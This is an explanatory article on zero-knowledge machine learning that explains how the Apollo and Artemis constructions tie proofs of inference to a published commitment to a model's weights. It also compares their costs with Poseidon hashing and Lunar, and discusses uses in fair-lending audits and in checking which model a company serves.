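# Apollo and Artemis: proving that a zero-knowledge machine learning proof used a committed model

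## Why a proof of inference must be tied to a committed model

Zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that someone ran a machine learning computation correctly while hiding the model's weights, the data or both. Most research in the field concerns proofs of inference, which show that a hidden model produced a particular output from a particular input. Such a proof doesn't show which model that was. The model's owner can fix this by publishing a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, and extending every later proof to show that the computation used the committed weights. This extra check has taken over 90% of the proving time for some models. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) introduced two constructions, Apollo and Artemis, that remove most of this extra proving time.

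Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a neural network. An auditor examines the model under a confidentiality agreement, finds no unlawful discrimination and approves it. The lender keeps the weights secret because competitors would copy them and applicants would learn to use them to manipulate their scores. Months later, a customer is refused a loan and receives a zero-knowledge proof with the decision, which the customer's software checks and accepts.

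The customer learns from the proof only that the lender knows some set of weights that, in the declared architecture, produces a refusal for this application. (The architecture is often public. For example, ZKAudit, an auditing protocol designed by Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), hides a provider's weights but not the architecture.) Nothing connects those weights with the ones the auditor saw. The lender may have retrained the model since, switched to a cheaper one, or built one to turn this customer down. The last is easy, because anyone free to choose the weights can set those of the final layer to zero and its bias to whatever produces a refusal.

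*Visibility*, a documentation page for the open-source zkML tool EZKL, illustrates the problem with a toy model that computes z = cx + y, where c is the only weight. Suppose that the audited model has c = 3 and a customer submits x = 2 and y = 1, so the honest output is 7. A prover who wants 11 can set c = 5 and truthfully prove that some secret c gives 11. If the prover had earlier published a hash of the audited c, and the proof also had to show that the secret c matches that hash, the prover could not use c = 5.

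The lecture slides *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Secure and Private Machine Learning* (Fiore, 2024), which also use a loan decision as an example, treat this as a matter of fairness, meaning that every client should face the same decision process. In Fiore's scheme, the provider first commits to the weights W. For each client, it then proves both that the output is what W gives on the client's data and that W is what the commitment contains. A provider who secretly uses different weights W′ for one client would have to show that the original commitment contains W′ too.

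### Proofs, witnesses and commitments

These proofs are SNARKs, or succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. The public values, here the application and the decision, are denoted x. The witness w consists of the values that only the prover knows, here the weights and the network's intermediate results. A relation R contains the pairs (x, w) for which the computation is correct. The prover runs an algorithm on x and w to produce a short proof π. The verifier runs another algorithm on x and π, without seeing w, and accepts or rejects the proof. Knowledge soundness means that a prover with realistic computing power cannot get a proof accepted without knowing a w that satisfies R. If the proof also reveals nothing about w except that it satisfies R, it is a zk-SNARK.

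The verifier therefore learns only that there exists a w with R(x, w) = 1. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write the inference statement as f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0, with the input x and the prediction ŷ public and the parameters θ in the witness. The problem is that the prover can use any θ that solves the equation.

A commitment ties the owner to one set of weights, w. The owner computes c = Commit(w, r), where r is a random number, and publishes c. The commitment is binding if nobody can find a different w′, with any r′, that gives the same c. It is hiding if c reveals nothing about w. Hiding depends on r because, as the documentation of Midnight, a blockchain project, explains, anyone can test a guess against a hash that contains no randomness, and can notice when the same hidden value turns up twice. Without r, a competitor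 could check whether the lender's secret credit model is just a copy of a model already in circulation.

The commitments that matter most here are polynomial commitments. The owner reads the list of d weights as the coefficients of a polynomial,

w(X) = w₀ + w₁X + w₂X² + … + w_{d−1}X^{d−1},

and commits to that. Later the owner can prove that w(β) = ρ for a chosen point β without revealing the weights themselves. One point is enough to compare two whole models, because two different polynomials of degree below d agree at fewer than d points. Proof systems of this kind do their arithmetic in a field of around 2²⁵⁴ elements. Two different models with 3.5 million weights each would agree at a random point with a probability below one in 2²³⁰. The point has to be a verifier challenge, a random number that the prover learns only after committing. Otherwise the prover could pick weights to fit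 it. In a non-interactive proof no verifier is present to choose the number, so the prover derives it by hashing the transcript of everything sent so far.

Two polynomial commitment schemes dominate in zkML, KZG and IPA. Thakore (2025), in *Variants of KZG*, written for the research notes of zkSecurity, sets out how KZG works. A setup procedure picks a secret number s, publishes encodings of its powers as points on an elliptic curve, and destroys s. The commitment to a polynomial f is an encoding of f(s). To prove that f(u) = v, the prover uses the fact that f(X) − v is divisible by X − u exactly when the claim is true, and sends a commitment to the quotient q(X). The verifier then checks the equation

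f(s) − v = q(s) · (s − u)

without knowing s, by means of a pairing, an operation on elliptic curves that makes it possible to check one multiplication between encoded values. The check is fast however large f is. The weakness is s. Someone who kept it could choose a false v, work out the number q(s) that balances the equation, and pass the check. KZG therefore needs a trusted setup, in which users rely on the secret's destruction. IPA, the inner product argument, uses public parameters that anyone can generate without a secret, and the verifier pays for this with work that grows with the size of the polynomial. Both schemes are homomorphic, meaning that the sum of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of the two polynomials.

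### The grid, and the relation to be proved

To prove anything about a neural network, the prover has to turn its computation into equations. Halo2, the proof system behind much recent zkML, lays the computation out in a Plonkish grid, which the documentation of Zcash, the cryptocurrency project that developed it, describes as a rectangular matrix of values. Fixed columns hold constants that belong to the circuit, instance columns hold public values, and advice columns hold the witness. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describe three kinds of constraint on the cells:

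- A custom gate is an equation over the cells of a row. The gate qᵢ · (aᵢ · bᵢ − cᵢ) = 0 forces cᵢ to be the product of aᵢ and bᵢ wherever the selector qᵢ is 1.
- A copy constraint forces two cells anywhere in the grid to hold the same value, so that the output of one layer can serve as the input of the next.
- A lookup forces a group of cells to match some row of a table. Kang and colleagues use lookups for functions such as ReLU, which are awkward to write as polynomials.

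The prover then turns each column into a polynomial whose value at ωʲ is the column's j-th cell, where ω is a fixed root of unity, and commits to that polynomial. The prover makes these internal commitments anew for every proof, and they cover whole columns, including weights, intermediate results and random filler. The external commitment, which the lender published after the audit, covers only the weights.

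A SNARK that ties its witness to an external commitment is a commit-and-prove SNARK, or CP-SNARK. Lycklama and colleagues take the definition from LegoSNARK, a 2019 paper by Campanelli, Fiore and Querol. Split the witness into parts w₁, …, wₘ, which the prover has committed to, and a remainder such as the intermediate results, which it has not. The public side now includes the commitments c₁, …, cₘ, and the hidden side includes their random numbers r₁, …, rₘ. The new relation holds when

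(x, w) ∈ R, and for every i from 1 to m, cᵢ opens to wᵢ with randomness rᵢ.

For the lender, m can be 1, with w₁ containing all the weights, or the owner can commit to each layer separately. Either way, the weights in the second condition are the same ones that R uses in the computation. Separate proofs of the inference and the commitment would not guarantee this, because the prover could use different weights in each.

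### Recomputing the commitment inside the proof

Most zkML systems don't prove that the model used matches a published commitment. Those that do usually recompute the commitment inside the proven computation and compare the result with the published string. This is easy to design but slow to run, because elliptic-curve commitments and SNARKs generally rest on different algebraic structures. The prover must therefore emulate each curve operation with many additions and multiplications in the SNARK's own field. Curves designed to fit that field better, such as Zcash's Jubjub, need fewer constraints, but still many.

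Hashing is the alternative. An ordinary hash function like SHA-256 is even less efficient than the curves, because it manipulates bits, which a proof system built for field arithmetic handles poorly. Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, consists of field additions and multiplications and is more efficient than both. Kang and colleagues used it in 2022 to prove inferences of MobileNet v2, an image classifier, with hidden weights. Their circuit hashes the weights and makes the hash public. They found that committing to the weights took about as much work as proving the inference.

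Better engineering can reduce the number of constraints needed to hash the weights, but that number still grows in proportion to the number of weights because every weight has to pass through the hash. The constraints for the inference need not grow at the same rate. A convolutional network applies each weight at many positions of an image, so there is a lot of arithmetic to prove per weight and the hash is small by comparison. In a fully connected layer, each weight is used in a single multiplication, so hashing the weight takes far more arithmetic than the inference does.

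One way to avoid the hash is to build the weights into the circuit, which EZKL offers as its "fixed" setting. Proofs then work only for the weights present at setup, and the verification key acts as an implicit commitment to them. But each retrained model needs a new setup and a new verifier, whereas a hashed model needs only a new hash. According to EZKL's documentation, fixed weights are also open to dictionary attacks, in which someone tries candidate weights until a set matches.

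### Linking commitments: LegoSNARK and Lunar

LegoSNARK started a different line of work, based on the observation that a SNARK already commits to its witness. If these internal commitments contain the weights, the prover can leave the commitment function out of the circuit and instead supply a linking proof, which shows that an internal and an external commitment contain the same values. LegoSNARK did this for Groth16, an older proof system. Eclipse, from 2021, covers a wider family of proof systems, but its verifier does work in proportion to the size of the committed data, which is a lot of work when that data is an entire model.

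Lunar, a 2021 paper by Campanelli, Fiore and three co-authors, comes closest to what zkML needs. The obstacle is that the two commitments place the weights in different positions. The external polynomial lists them from the first position, but in the grid they may begin at row 100, with other values above and below. Lunar's prover makes a new commitment to the weights, moved to their rows in the grid, and gives a shifting proof that the new commitment still holds the same polynomial. A linking proof then shows that the shifted polynomial f and the column polynomial a agree on the set S of those rows, which is true exactly when f(X) − a(X) is a multiple of the polynomial that vanishes on S. As in KZG's check, a pairing tests this at the secret point of the setup, so the prover never has to reveal a value of the weight polynomial.

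Each pair of proofs covers one contiguous run of weights in one column. Suppose the external commitment lists eight weights, numbered 0 to 7, and the grid has weights 0 to 3 in one column and 4 to 7 in another. That makes two runs and two pairs of proofs. If the first column instead holds its weights in the order 0, 1, 3, 2, it has three runs, and the total rises to four pairs. Real layouts are much less orderly because compilers arrange the grid for fast proving. The compiler that Lycklama and colleagues used places weights along rows, so neighbouring weights land in different columns. They had to transpose the layout to make Lunar workable, and an inference of MobileNet still took 20 shifting proofs and 20 linking proofs.

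Lunar's other limitation is that its shifting and linking proofs use pairings to check KZG-style commitments, which need a trusted setup. The lender's customer would have to believe that nobody kept the setup's secret s, because a lender who had it could forge the link between the audited weights and any others.

### Unblinded commitments and what they leak

EZKL can do the check with almost no extra work. Its kzgcommit setting puts KZG commitments to the weights in the proof file. The proof system has to commit to its columns anyway, so if the weights have their own columns, the internal commitment can also serve as the external one, and the verifier only has to compare two strings. The strings match from one proof to the next only if the columns hold exactly the same values each time. Halo2 normally fills some unused cells of each advice column with fresh random numbers, known as blinding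 values, so that two proofs about the same weights produce different commitments. Lycklama and colleagues point out that EZKL's variant leaves out the blinding values and is therefore not zero-knowledge.

To let the verifier check the proof system's equations, the prover reveals the value of every column polynomial at one or more random points in each proof. If a column contains only weights, each value gives a linear equation in those weights. For example, a model with weights 2, 5 and 1 could have the column polynomial w(X) = 2 + 5X + X². If three proofs reveal that w(1) = 8, w(2) = 16 and w(3) = 26, anyone who collects them can recover the weights, because only one polynomial of degree two or less passes through those three points.

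Solving the equations this way takes many proofs at realistic sizes, since a full column of 2²⁰ rows would need about a million openings. No single customer will see that many, but customers can pool their proofs, and a large lender may well decide a million applications. Even the first proof does some harm, because a single revealed value is enough to confirm or rule out any guess at the contents of that column.

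Adding blinding values to the external commitment only delays the leak. A column with p + 1 random values among its cells can be opened at p points outside the grid's own without revealing anything about the other cells. This is enough for an internal commitment, because the prover draws new random values for each proof and knows how many openings one proof involves. The external commitment keeps the same random values for as long as it is in use, so the openings from every proof count toward the same limit of p. Lycklama and colleagues found this flaw in VerITAS, a system for verifying edits to images. VerITAS uses the externally committed polynomial directly in the argument that enforces the copy constraints, so each proof reveals more of the polynomial's values. The lender would have to choose p on the day of the audit, before knowing how many customers will ask for a proof.

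## How much the commitment check costs

With KZG commitments, Apollo and Artemis add 1% to 15% to the time it takes to prove an inference. Hashing the weights inside the proof with Poseidon makes proving take 3.3 to 17.1 times as long. Lycklama and colleagues obtained these figures for the June 2025 revision of their paper by proving the same inferences with no commitment check and with each of Poseidon, Lunar, Apollo and Artemis.

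### The 2025 experiment

The seven models range from a classifier of handwritten digits with 8,100 parameters to a distilled version of the language model GPT-2 with 81.3 million. The other five are the image classifier ResNet-18 (281,000), the recommendation model DLRM (764,000), MobileNet (3.5 million), the image classifier VGG-16 (15.2 million) and a small version of the image generator Stable Diffusion (19.5 million). The models also differ in how much arithmetic they do per parameter, which affects hashing's share of the work. The diffusion model performs about 1,200 operations per parameter, VGG-16 about 41 and GPT-2 only 2.3.

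Lycklama and colleagues built every proof in Halo2, using the ZKML compiler (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) to turn each model into a grid. They rented machines from Amazon, with 32 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory for the three smallest models, and 128 processors and 1 TB for VGG-16 and GPT-2. The diffusion model needed a machine with 2 TB. No complete implementation of Lunar existed, so they wrote one and gave it a fast method of polynomial division to keep it competitive.

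In the table, prover overhead is proving time with the check divided by proving time without it. The ranges cover the models each method could handle. The other columns list the figure for VGG-16 first and the figure for GPT-2 second.

| Commitment scheme | Check | Prover overhead | Verifier time | Proof size | Prover memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | None | 1x | 14 ms / 14 ms | 16 kB / 15 kB | 84 GB / 609 GB |
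| KZG | Poseidon | 3.3–17.1x | 15 ms / failed | 15 kB / failed | 633 GB / over 4,096 GB |
| KZG | Lunar | higher than Apollo's | 158 ms / 130 ms | 27 kB / 24 kB | 84 GB / 607 GB |
| KZG | Apollo | 1.01–1.15x | 50 ms / 39 ms | 18 kB / 16 kB | 90 GB / 643 GB |
| KZG | Artemis | 1.01–1.15x | 13 ms / 14 ms | 17 kB / 15 kB | 95 GB / 679 GB |
| IPA | None | 1x | 0.84 s / 6.4 s | 17 kB / 17 kB | 74 GB / 540 GB |
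| IPA | Poseidon | 3.2–17.8x | 10.4 s / failed | 17 kB / failed | 556 GB / failed |
| IPA | Artemis | 1.03–1.45x | 0.97 s / 6.6 s | 20 kB / 19 kB | 82 GB / 589 GB |

For VGG-16, Lycklama and colleagues report that the overhead of the commitment check falls from 11.5x to 1.1x, which reduces the check's share of proving time from 91% to about 9%. The work Poseidon requires grows roughly in line with the number of weights, and its proof for GPT-2 ran out of memory on the largest Amazon machine available, which had 4,096 GB.

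Lunar does better than Poseidon on some models and worse on others, because it needs many linking proofs when a model has many columns relative to its number of weights. Apollo needs far fewer linking proofs, because its prover first copies the weights into extra columns of the grid, in the order in which the external commitment lists them. Artemis also copies the weights but needs no linking proofs. Its circuit computes the value of the weight polynomial at a random challenge β, and the prover shows that the external commitment gives the same value there. A random number added on both sides hides the value itself. With KZG, Artemis was faster than Apollo on every model. The copied weights make both constructions use extra memory. For GPT-2, Artemis increases memory use by 11%, from 609 GB without the check to 679 GB.

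Part of Artemis's lead over Apollo comes from Horner's method, which evaluates the weight polynomial without storing the powers of the challenge β in the grid. For GPT-2 with KZG, the ZKML compiler chose a grid of 13 columns and 2²⁵ rows, in which the 81.3 million weights take up three columns. Horner's method would add four columns to such a grid (three for the copied weights and one for the running result), while storing the powers would add seven.

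Lycklama and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how much time Horner's method saves. When describing the method, they say it cuts GPT-2's total proving time by 22%, which means that proving would take 28% longer without it. In their results, the increase ranges from 6% for MobileNet to 20% for VGG-16. The saving matters either way, because without Horner's method Artemis would be slightly slower than Apollo on VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

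### What the verifier pays to avoid a trusted setup

Lunar and Apollo depend on a trusted setup, which Artemis can avoid by using IPA instead of KZG. Proving times are similar with both schemes, but verification is much slower with IPA. Checking a GPT-2 proof with Artemis takes about 14 ms with KZG and 6.6 s with IPA. Almost all of the 6.6 s comes from IPA itself, since verification with IPA takes 6.4 s even without the commitment check.

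A customer checking one loan decision will hardly mind waiting 6.6 s, but checking a million such proofs would take 76 days of computing time with IPA and about four hours with KZG.

The trust KZG requires depends on how its setup was done. Chen and colleagues used parameters from a public ceremony with more than 75 participants, organised by the research group Privacy Scaling Explorations. In such a ceremony, each participant contributes part of the secret, and nobody can reconstruct it if at least one participant destroys their part.

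### The time for the whole proof

Proving an inference can take a long time even when the commitment check adds little. In 2024, Chen and colleagues needed 3,652 s, just over an hour, to prove one inference of the distilled GPT-2 with KZG, on the same type of machine that Lycklama and colleagues used for that model. An overhead of 1.15x would add nine minutes. For VGG-16, Chen and colleagues needed 637 s on a smaller machine. At that speed, the proof would take about two hours with an overhead of 11.5x and under twelve minutes with 1.1x.

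Newer systems have cut the hour to minutes or less. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list a published time of 21.8 s for zkGPT, a 2025 system that proves inferences of GPT-2. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, ran zkGPT on a machine with 192 cores and measured 147.7 s. Their input had 64 tokens and the published figure seems to be for 32, but doubling the input is unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold difference. They also found that zkGPT hardly speeds up beyond 16 threads, because the processors spend their time waiting for memory. Their system, zkComposer, splits GPT-2 into 12 parts and proves them in parallel, which cut the time to 30.6 s.

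Other systems handle much larger models, though some prove less about them. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) applies sampled layerwise proofs to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The prover divides the inference into 163 chunks and commits to the values passing between them. It then proves the first chunk, the last chunk and three chosen at random from the 161 in between. If exactly one of those 161 chunks is false, the sample has a 1.9% chance of including it.

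| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | What it proves | Measured or listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | Distilled GPT-2, 81.3 million parameters | 128 virtual processors, 1 TB | 3,652 s | One inference | Chen and colleagues |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 cores, 755 GB | 147.7 s | One inference | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| zkComposer | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 cores, 755 GB | 30.6 s | One inference | Sanjaya and colleagues |
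| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | CPU server | 174 tokens a minute | A whole generated text | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 803 s | One inference | Xia and colleagues |
| ZKTorch | One block of a network | CPU server | 400 s | That block only | Xia and colleagues |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens a second | Inference | Xia and colleagues |
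| Sampled layerwise proofs | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | CPU server, 2 TB | 1,259 s | 5 of 163 chunks, without zero knowledge | Lim and Yong |

The table shows that the hour-long proof came from the same generation of provers that Lycklama and colleagues used to test Artemis. It doesn't support a ranking, because the inputs, machines and security levels differ too much.

### Whether newer systems still need Artemis

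Many of the newer systems, including zkGPT, zkLLM and DeepProve, use the sumcheck protocol, which changes what a commitment check involves. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W to give Y. The prover represents each matrix as a polynomial in several variables that takes the matrix's entries as its values wherever every variable is 0 or 1. The verifier picks a random point (r, c), and the prover has to show that

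Y(r, c) = Σₖ W(r, k) · X(k, c),

where k runs over all combinations of 0s and 1s. If the sum has 2ⁿ terms, sumcheck reduces it in n rounds to a claim about a single product, W(r, s) · X(s, c), at a random point s. The verifier cannot work out W(r, s) without the weights, so the prover opens a commitment to W at that point.

This kind of prover therefore has to open a commitment to the weights anyway. If the owner published that commitment after the audit, opening it also ties the proof to the audited weights, so the prover doesn't need to copy the weights or link two commitments.

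Several systems already commit to the weights once and reuse the commitment. Xia and colleagues cite zkLLM and DeepProve as examples, and Lim and Yong also commit once, when they register a model. DeepProve's one-time setup took 295 to 460 s for a model with 270 million parameters, longer than the 270 s it took to prove a short input.

Xia and colleagues' measurements of VeriLoRA show most clearly how much time opening the weights adds. VeriLoRA proves single fine-tuning steps that keep the base model's weights fixed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, opening those weights took about 11.5 s regardless of input length. That was 30% of the proving time at 64 tokens and under 5% at 2,048, because the rest of the proof takes longer as the input grows.

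"Apollo and Artemis" reports the share of time that other systems spent on all commitments, to intermediate values as well as weights. Committing took 56% of the time in ZKTorch, which doesn't rely on sumcheck. In DeepProve, which does, committing took 18–25% and opening took another 5–9%. In Expander, which also relies on sumcheck, committing and opening together took at most 5.5% in a test on a single transformer block.

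Some running times are for proofs that aren't tied to the model's weights. Xia and colleagues timed a reworked public version of zkLLM and found that its proofs still passed after they changed the weights. That version's speed therefore doesn't show how long a proof tied to a committed model would take.

Reusing an unblinded commitment, such as EZKL's, can also leak the weights, because each new proof opens it at a new point. Lim and Yong's commitment is reusable, but they add no random masking and state that their proofs may reveal information about the weights, so the proofs aren't zero-knowledge.

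The protocol of Sanjaya and colleagues masks the weights with random values, but the prover makes a new commitment to them for each proof, so a verifier cannot tell whether two proofs used the same model. Publishing one masked commitment and reusing it would be unsafe, because the mask hides the weights for only a fixed number of openings.

A sumcheck system can have both properties if it keeps the opened value hidden or masks it with new randomness each time. Artemis masks the value by adding a new random number to the committed polynomial before each opening. It could also link a new commitment made inside each proof to a published one, a link that zkComposer lacks. Sanjaya and colleagues describe their system as complementary to Artemis.

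Lycklama and colleagues state that Artemis is fully compatible with sumcheck-based proofs, but they tested it only on Halo2, so their overheads don't necessarily apply to faster provers. Even 1% of the hour-long GPT-2 proof is 37 s, more than zkComposer needs for its entire proof. Some of the overhead comes from adding columns to Halo2's grid. A sumcheck prover wouldn't need those columns, so Artemis might add far less time to its proofs.

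## What a committed model lets an auditor verify

Lycklama and colleagues intend the commitment to link a one-time audit to every later proof of inference. One of their examples is a fraud detection model, which is an obvious candidate for regulation but stops working if fraudsters learn its details.

### One commitment for the audit and the decisions

For the lender, the procedure has four steps:

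1. The lender publishes a commitment c to its weights W.
2. The auditor receives W and the commitment's random number in confidence, recomputes c, tests the model and signs a certificate that names c.
3. With each decision, the lender proves that the weights in c produce that decision.
4. The customer's software checks the proof against the c in the certificate.

The auditor has to recompute c because the lender could otherwise hand over a fair model and publish a commitment to a different one.

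The lender can also withhold the weights from the auditor and supply a zero-knowledge proof of fairness instead. Suppose the requirement is that approval rates for two groups differ by at most τ on a dataset D. The lender then proves two statements at different times:

c opens to weights W with gap(W, D) ≤ τ

c opens to weights W with f_W(x) = y

Here x is the customer's application and y is the decision. Because the commitment is binding, both statements must be about the same W. A valid pair of proofs therefore shows that the model that refused this customer is the same model whose approval gap on D was at most τ.

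The proofs establish nothing about data outside D. If the lender chose D, it may have picked applications on which the model does well, so the auditor should choose D after the lender has committed. The commitment shows only that the model has stayed the same. If the auditor's tests miss a form of discrimination, the lender can keep discriminating in that way and attach a valid proof to every decision. It could also get two models certified and use the harsher one for some customers. A public register with one current commitment for each loan product would prevent that.

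Proofs also cover only the decisions for which someone demands them. A lender could use the certified model for customers who ask for a proof and another model for everyone else. A regulator can counter this by demanding proofs for a random sample of decisions after the lender has made them. The lender cannot produce a valid proof for a decision that differs from the one the certified model would have made. If there are 300 such decisions and the regulator samples 1% of all decisions, the chance of missing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

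### A fair-lending statistic for a bank supervisor

In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) built a version of the fairness proof for mortgage lending. It lets a bank prove to its supervisor how far its model's approval rates differ between white and nonwhite applicants, without handing over the weights or the customers' records. They tested it on public US mortgage data from 2022, using a logistic regression on income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio.

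The supervisor issues a number that determines which applications go into the test, so the bank cannot choose flattering ones. The circuit runs the model on those applications and counts the approvals in each group. A single circuit for the whole sample failed because the running totals exceeded the range of numbers it could handle, so Uddin and colleagues split the 32,768 applications into 32 chunks of 1,024 and proved each chunk separately. Each chunk took about four seconds to prove, and checking all 32 proofs took less than two seconds. Anyone can add up the published counts and calculate the gap between groups. It was 0.0624 in the sample, compared with 0.0653 for all 102,477 applications that they had kept out of training.

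An auditor needs a large sample to catch moderate violations. In simulations with a permitted gap of 0.05 and a true gap of 0.07, a statistical test flagged the model 13% of the time with 1,024 applications and 89% of the time with 32,768.

The proof guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, even if the data is bad. In an early run, one application had an absurd loan-to-value ratio, probably a placeholder code. After Uddin and colleagues limited extreme values and retrained the model, its gap on the full held-out data fell from 0.0911 to 0.0653, but either figure could have come with a valid proof.

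They also proved a calibration error, which measures how well the model's predicted probabilities match what happened. This result shows how much the proof's arithmetic departs from the model's own. Circuits usually use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, while models normally use floating point. On the same applications, the calibration error was 0.33360 in the circuit and 0.33397 in ordinary arithmetic, a difference that would rarely matter to a supervisor.

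Parts of the design are still proposals. The experiment used a fixed string in place of the supervisor's number. The bank doesn't commit to the full pool of applications beforehand, so it could remove unfavourable ones before the number arrives. The threat model assumes that each test reveals only a pass or fail, but the implementation publishes counts for every chunk.

The design also calls for a separate commitment to the weights, but Uddin and colleagues state that their implementation doesn't have one. EZKL builds the weights into the circuit, so only the verification key ties a proof to a model. In their test, a proof from one model failed verification against the key of a retrained one. But if the bank discloses its weights separately, the supervisor has no independent commitment to check them against.

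The lack of a commitment matters more when the bank has several things to prove. The approval gap, the calibration error and an individual loan decision each need their own circuit and therefore their own key. Without seeing the weights, a supervisor cannot tell whether the three keys belong to the same model. The bank could prove fairness with one model and decide loans with another. With a commit-and-prove construction, all three proofs would refer to the same c, and the supervisor would only have to compare one string.

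A construction as fast as Artemis isn't necessary for this model, since hashing its five parameters inside each proof would take almost no computation. For a large neural network, the commitment check would add the most work per application to proofs of individual loan decisions, because each of those proofs covers one application, while a fairness proof uses the same check for 1,024.

It is less clear who would ask for these proofs. *ZK-SR117* appeared in August 2026 and follows SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) had replaced SR 11-7 that April. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, as the calibration proof does. But banks face no supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance.

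Demand for the approval gap, which measures unequal results, may have weakened too. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took effect on 21 July. Under the rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent.

Banks themselves might have more use for such proofs when they buy models from vendors. The new guidance says they should validate these models and notes that vendors may withhold the code, data or methodology. A vendor could commit to the weights and prove the model's performance on the bank's own data.

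### Which model answers through a company's interface

Someone who uses a frontier model through a company's interface cannot see which model produces the answers. The company may have substituted a smaller model, compressed the weights or changed the hidden instructions to save money. A regulator who tested a model before release also cannot tell whether the public is getting the same one.

In *Beyond Training*, published in September, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms for governing deployed models, including zero-knowledge proofs of inference. The paper relies on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon dated 22 May, when none of the four offered such proofs. Ansari rated the proofs "Requires R&D", meaning that key components are missing and deployment is roughly five to ten years away. Ansari's reason is that proofs for frontier models cost orders of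 magnitude more than is commercially viable.

That estimate looks too long, given how fast newer provers such as Attestable already are. Companies may also have little reason to offer proofs. Ansari compares three sets of rules based on training compute, including the EU AI Act's, and finds that none imposes an obligation on inference.

Faster provers won't remove the mismatch between fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic. For a loan model, the two versions should disagree only on borderline applications, and the lender can avoid these disagreements by submitting the fixed-point version for audit and using it for its decisions. In a language model, a rounding difference can change one token and then all the text after it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that an honest company may then be unable to prove an answer that its own model gave.

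FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, produces proofs for answers from the floating-point model that the company serves. The company commits once to the weights, the number formats, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each token. Software records intermediate values while the model answers. Afterwards, a prover takes a random sample of steps and shows that each result is within a published rounding tolerance of the correct one. Each check starts from the recorded inputs to that step, so rounding errors don't build up across steps.

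The published commitment serves the same purpose as the external commitment in Artemis, but Song constructs it differently. The prover opens it only inside the proof, so reusing it doesn't gradually reveal the weights, whereas reusing EZKL's unblinded commitments does.

By default, the prover draws 105 samples from each of three pools: computation on the input, computation for the generated text, and the choice of tokens. If at least half of any pool is wrong, a single attempt passes with a probability of at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The company can make many attempts in private, because it derives the sample by hashing its own transcript. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which gives

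2⁶⁴ · 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹,

and sets the overall limit at 2⁻⁴⁰ to leave room for other errors.

The guarantee doesn't apply when less than half of each pool is wrong. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. The default threshold can still catch the substitution of a whole model. In Song's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 596 million parameters, swapping in another small model or compressing the weights to four bits put all the computation outside the tolerance, as the protocol counts it. A regulator who needs to know that every sentence came from the approved model would need a stricter threshold.

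Proving is still slow. With the default settings and 152 tokens, a consumer GPU took 3,878 s to prove one answer from Qwen3-0.6B, and an ordinary processor took 12 s to check it. The company also has to prove once that its commitment is well formed, and this took another hour. A newer version of the prover took 450 s on a larger GPU, with 153 samples and weaker security settings. Song's trials on larger models were only partial. The trial on a model with 4 billion parameters drew only a few samples, and the trial on one with 30 billion left the checked weights public.

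The method also assumes that the company's software keeps its rounding errors within the published tolerance. The assumption held for all 392,928 blocks of computation that Song checked in two small models. It failed under a default setting of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, where some errors were more than 30 times the tolerance. Such a failure doesn't help a company cheat, but it prevents an honest company from proving its answer. It can also leak information about the model's hidden values, because they determine whether a proof is possible.

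Even a flawless proof identifies the model only by its commitment, so someone still has to test the model. An evaluator could do this through the company's interface, without seeing the weights, by collecting a proof with each test answer. The results would then apply to the committed model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that valid proofs over committed weights do not establish how much computation the provider did.

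### Trusted hardware and re-execution

Trusted hardware runs the model at close to normal speed in a protected part of a chip, which signs a statement about the code it ran. The chip can also hash the weights directly, without a circuit, so tying the answer to a committed model adds very little work. But the verifier must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware and assume that nobody can break into the protected area. Uddin and colleagues cite Foreshadow and Plundervolt, two attacks on Intel's version. They see the choice between trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs as a policy decision about whether removing that trust is worth the slower speed and extra engineering.

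Ansari rates trusted hardware as "Near-term", meaning two to three years away. The components already exist, but the four companies haven't made them available through their model interfaces.

In re-execution, a simpler method, someone who has the weights runs the model again and compares the results. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, TOPLOC, in which the provider supplies a compact record of the model's last internal values. According to the paper, the verifier needs the weights and a GPU with enough memory to repeat the inference. It may also need the hidden instructions and the random seed that the provider used to choose tokens. Each check takes about as much computation as the original answer, far less than producing a zero-knowledge proof.

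A verifier doesn't have to rely on the company's account of what it ran if the company trusts it with the weights. A regulator with that access has little need for Artemis, since it can use an ordinary hash to check whether the weights have changed, but the public would then have to rely on the regulator's word.

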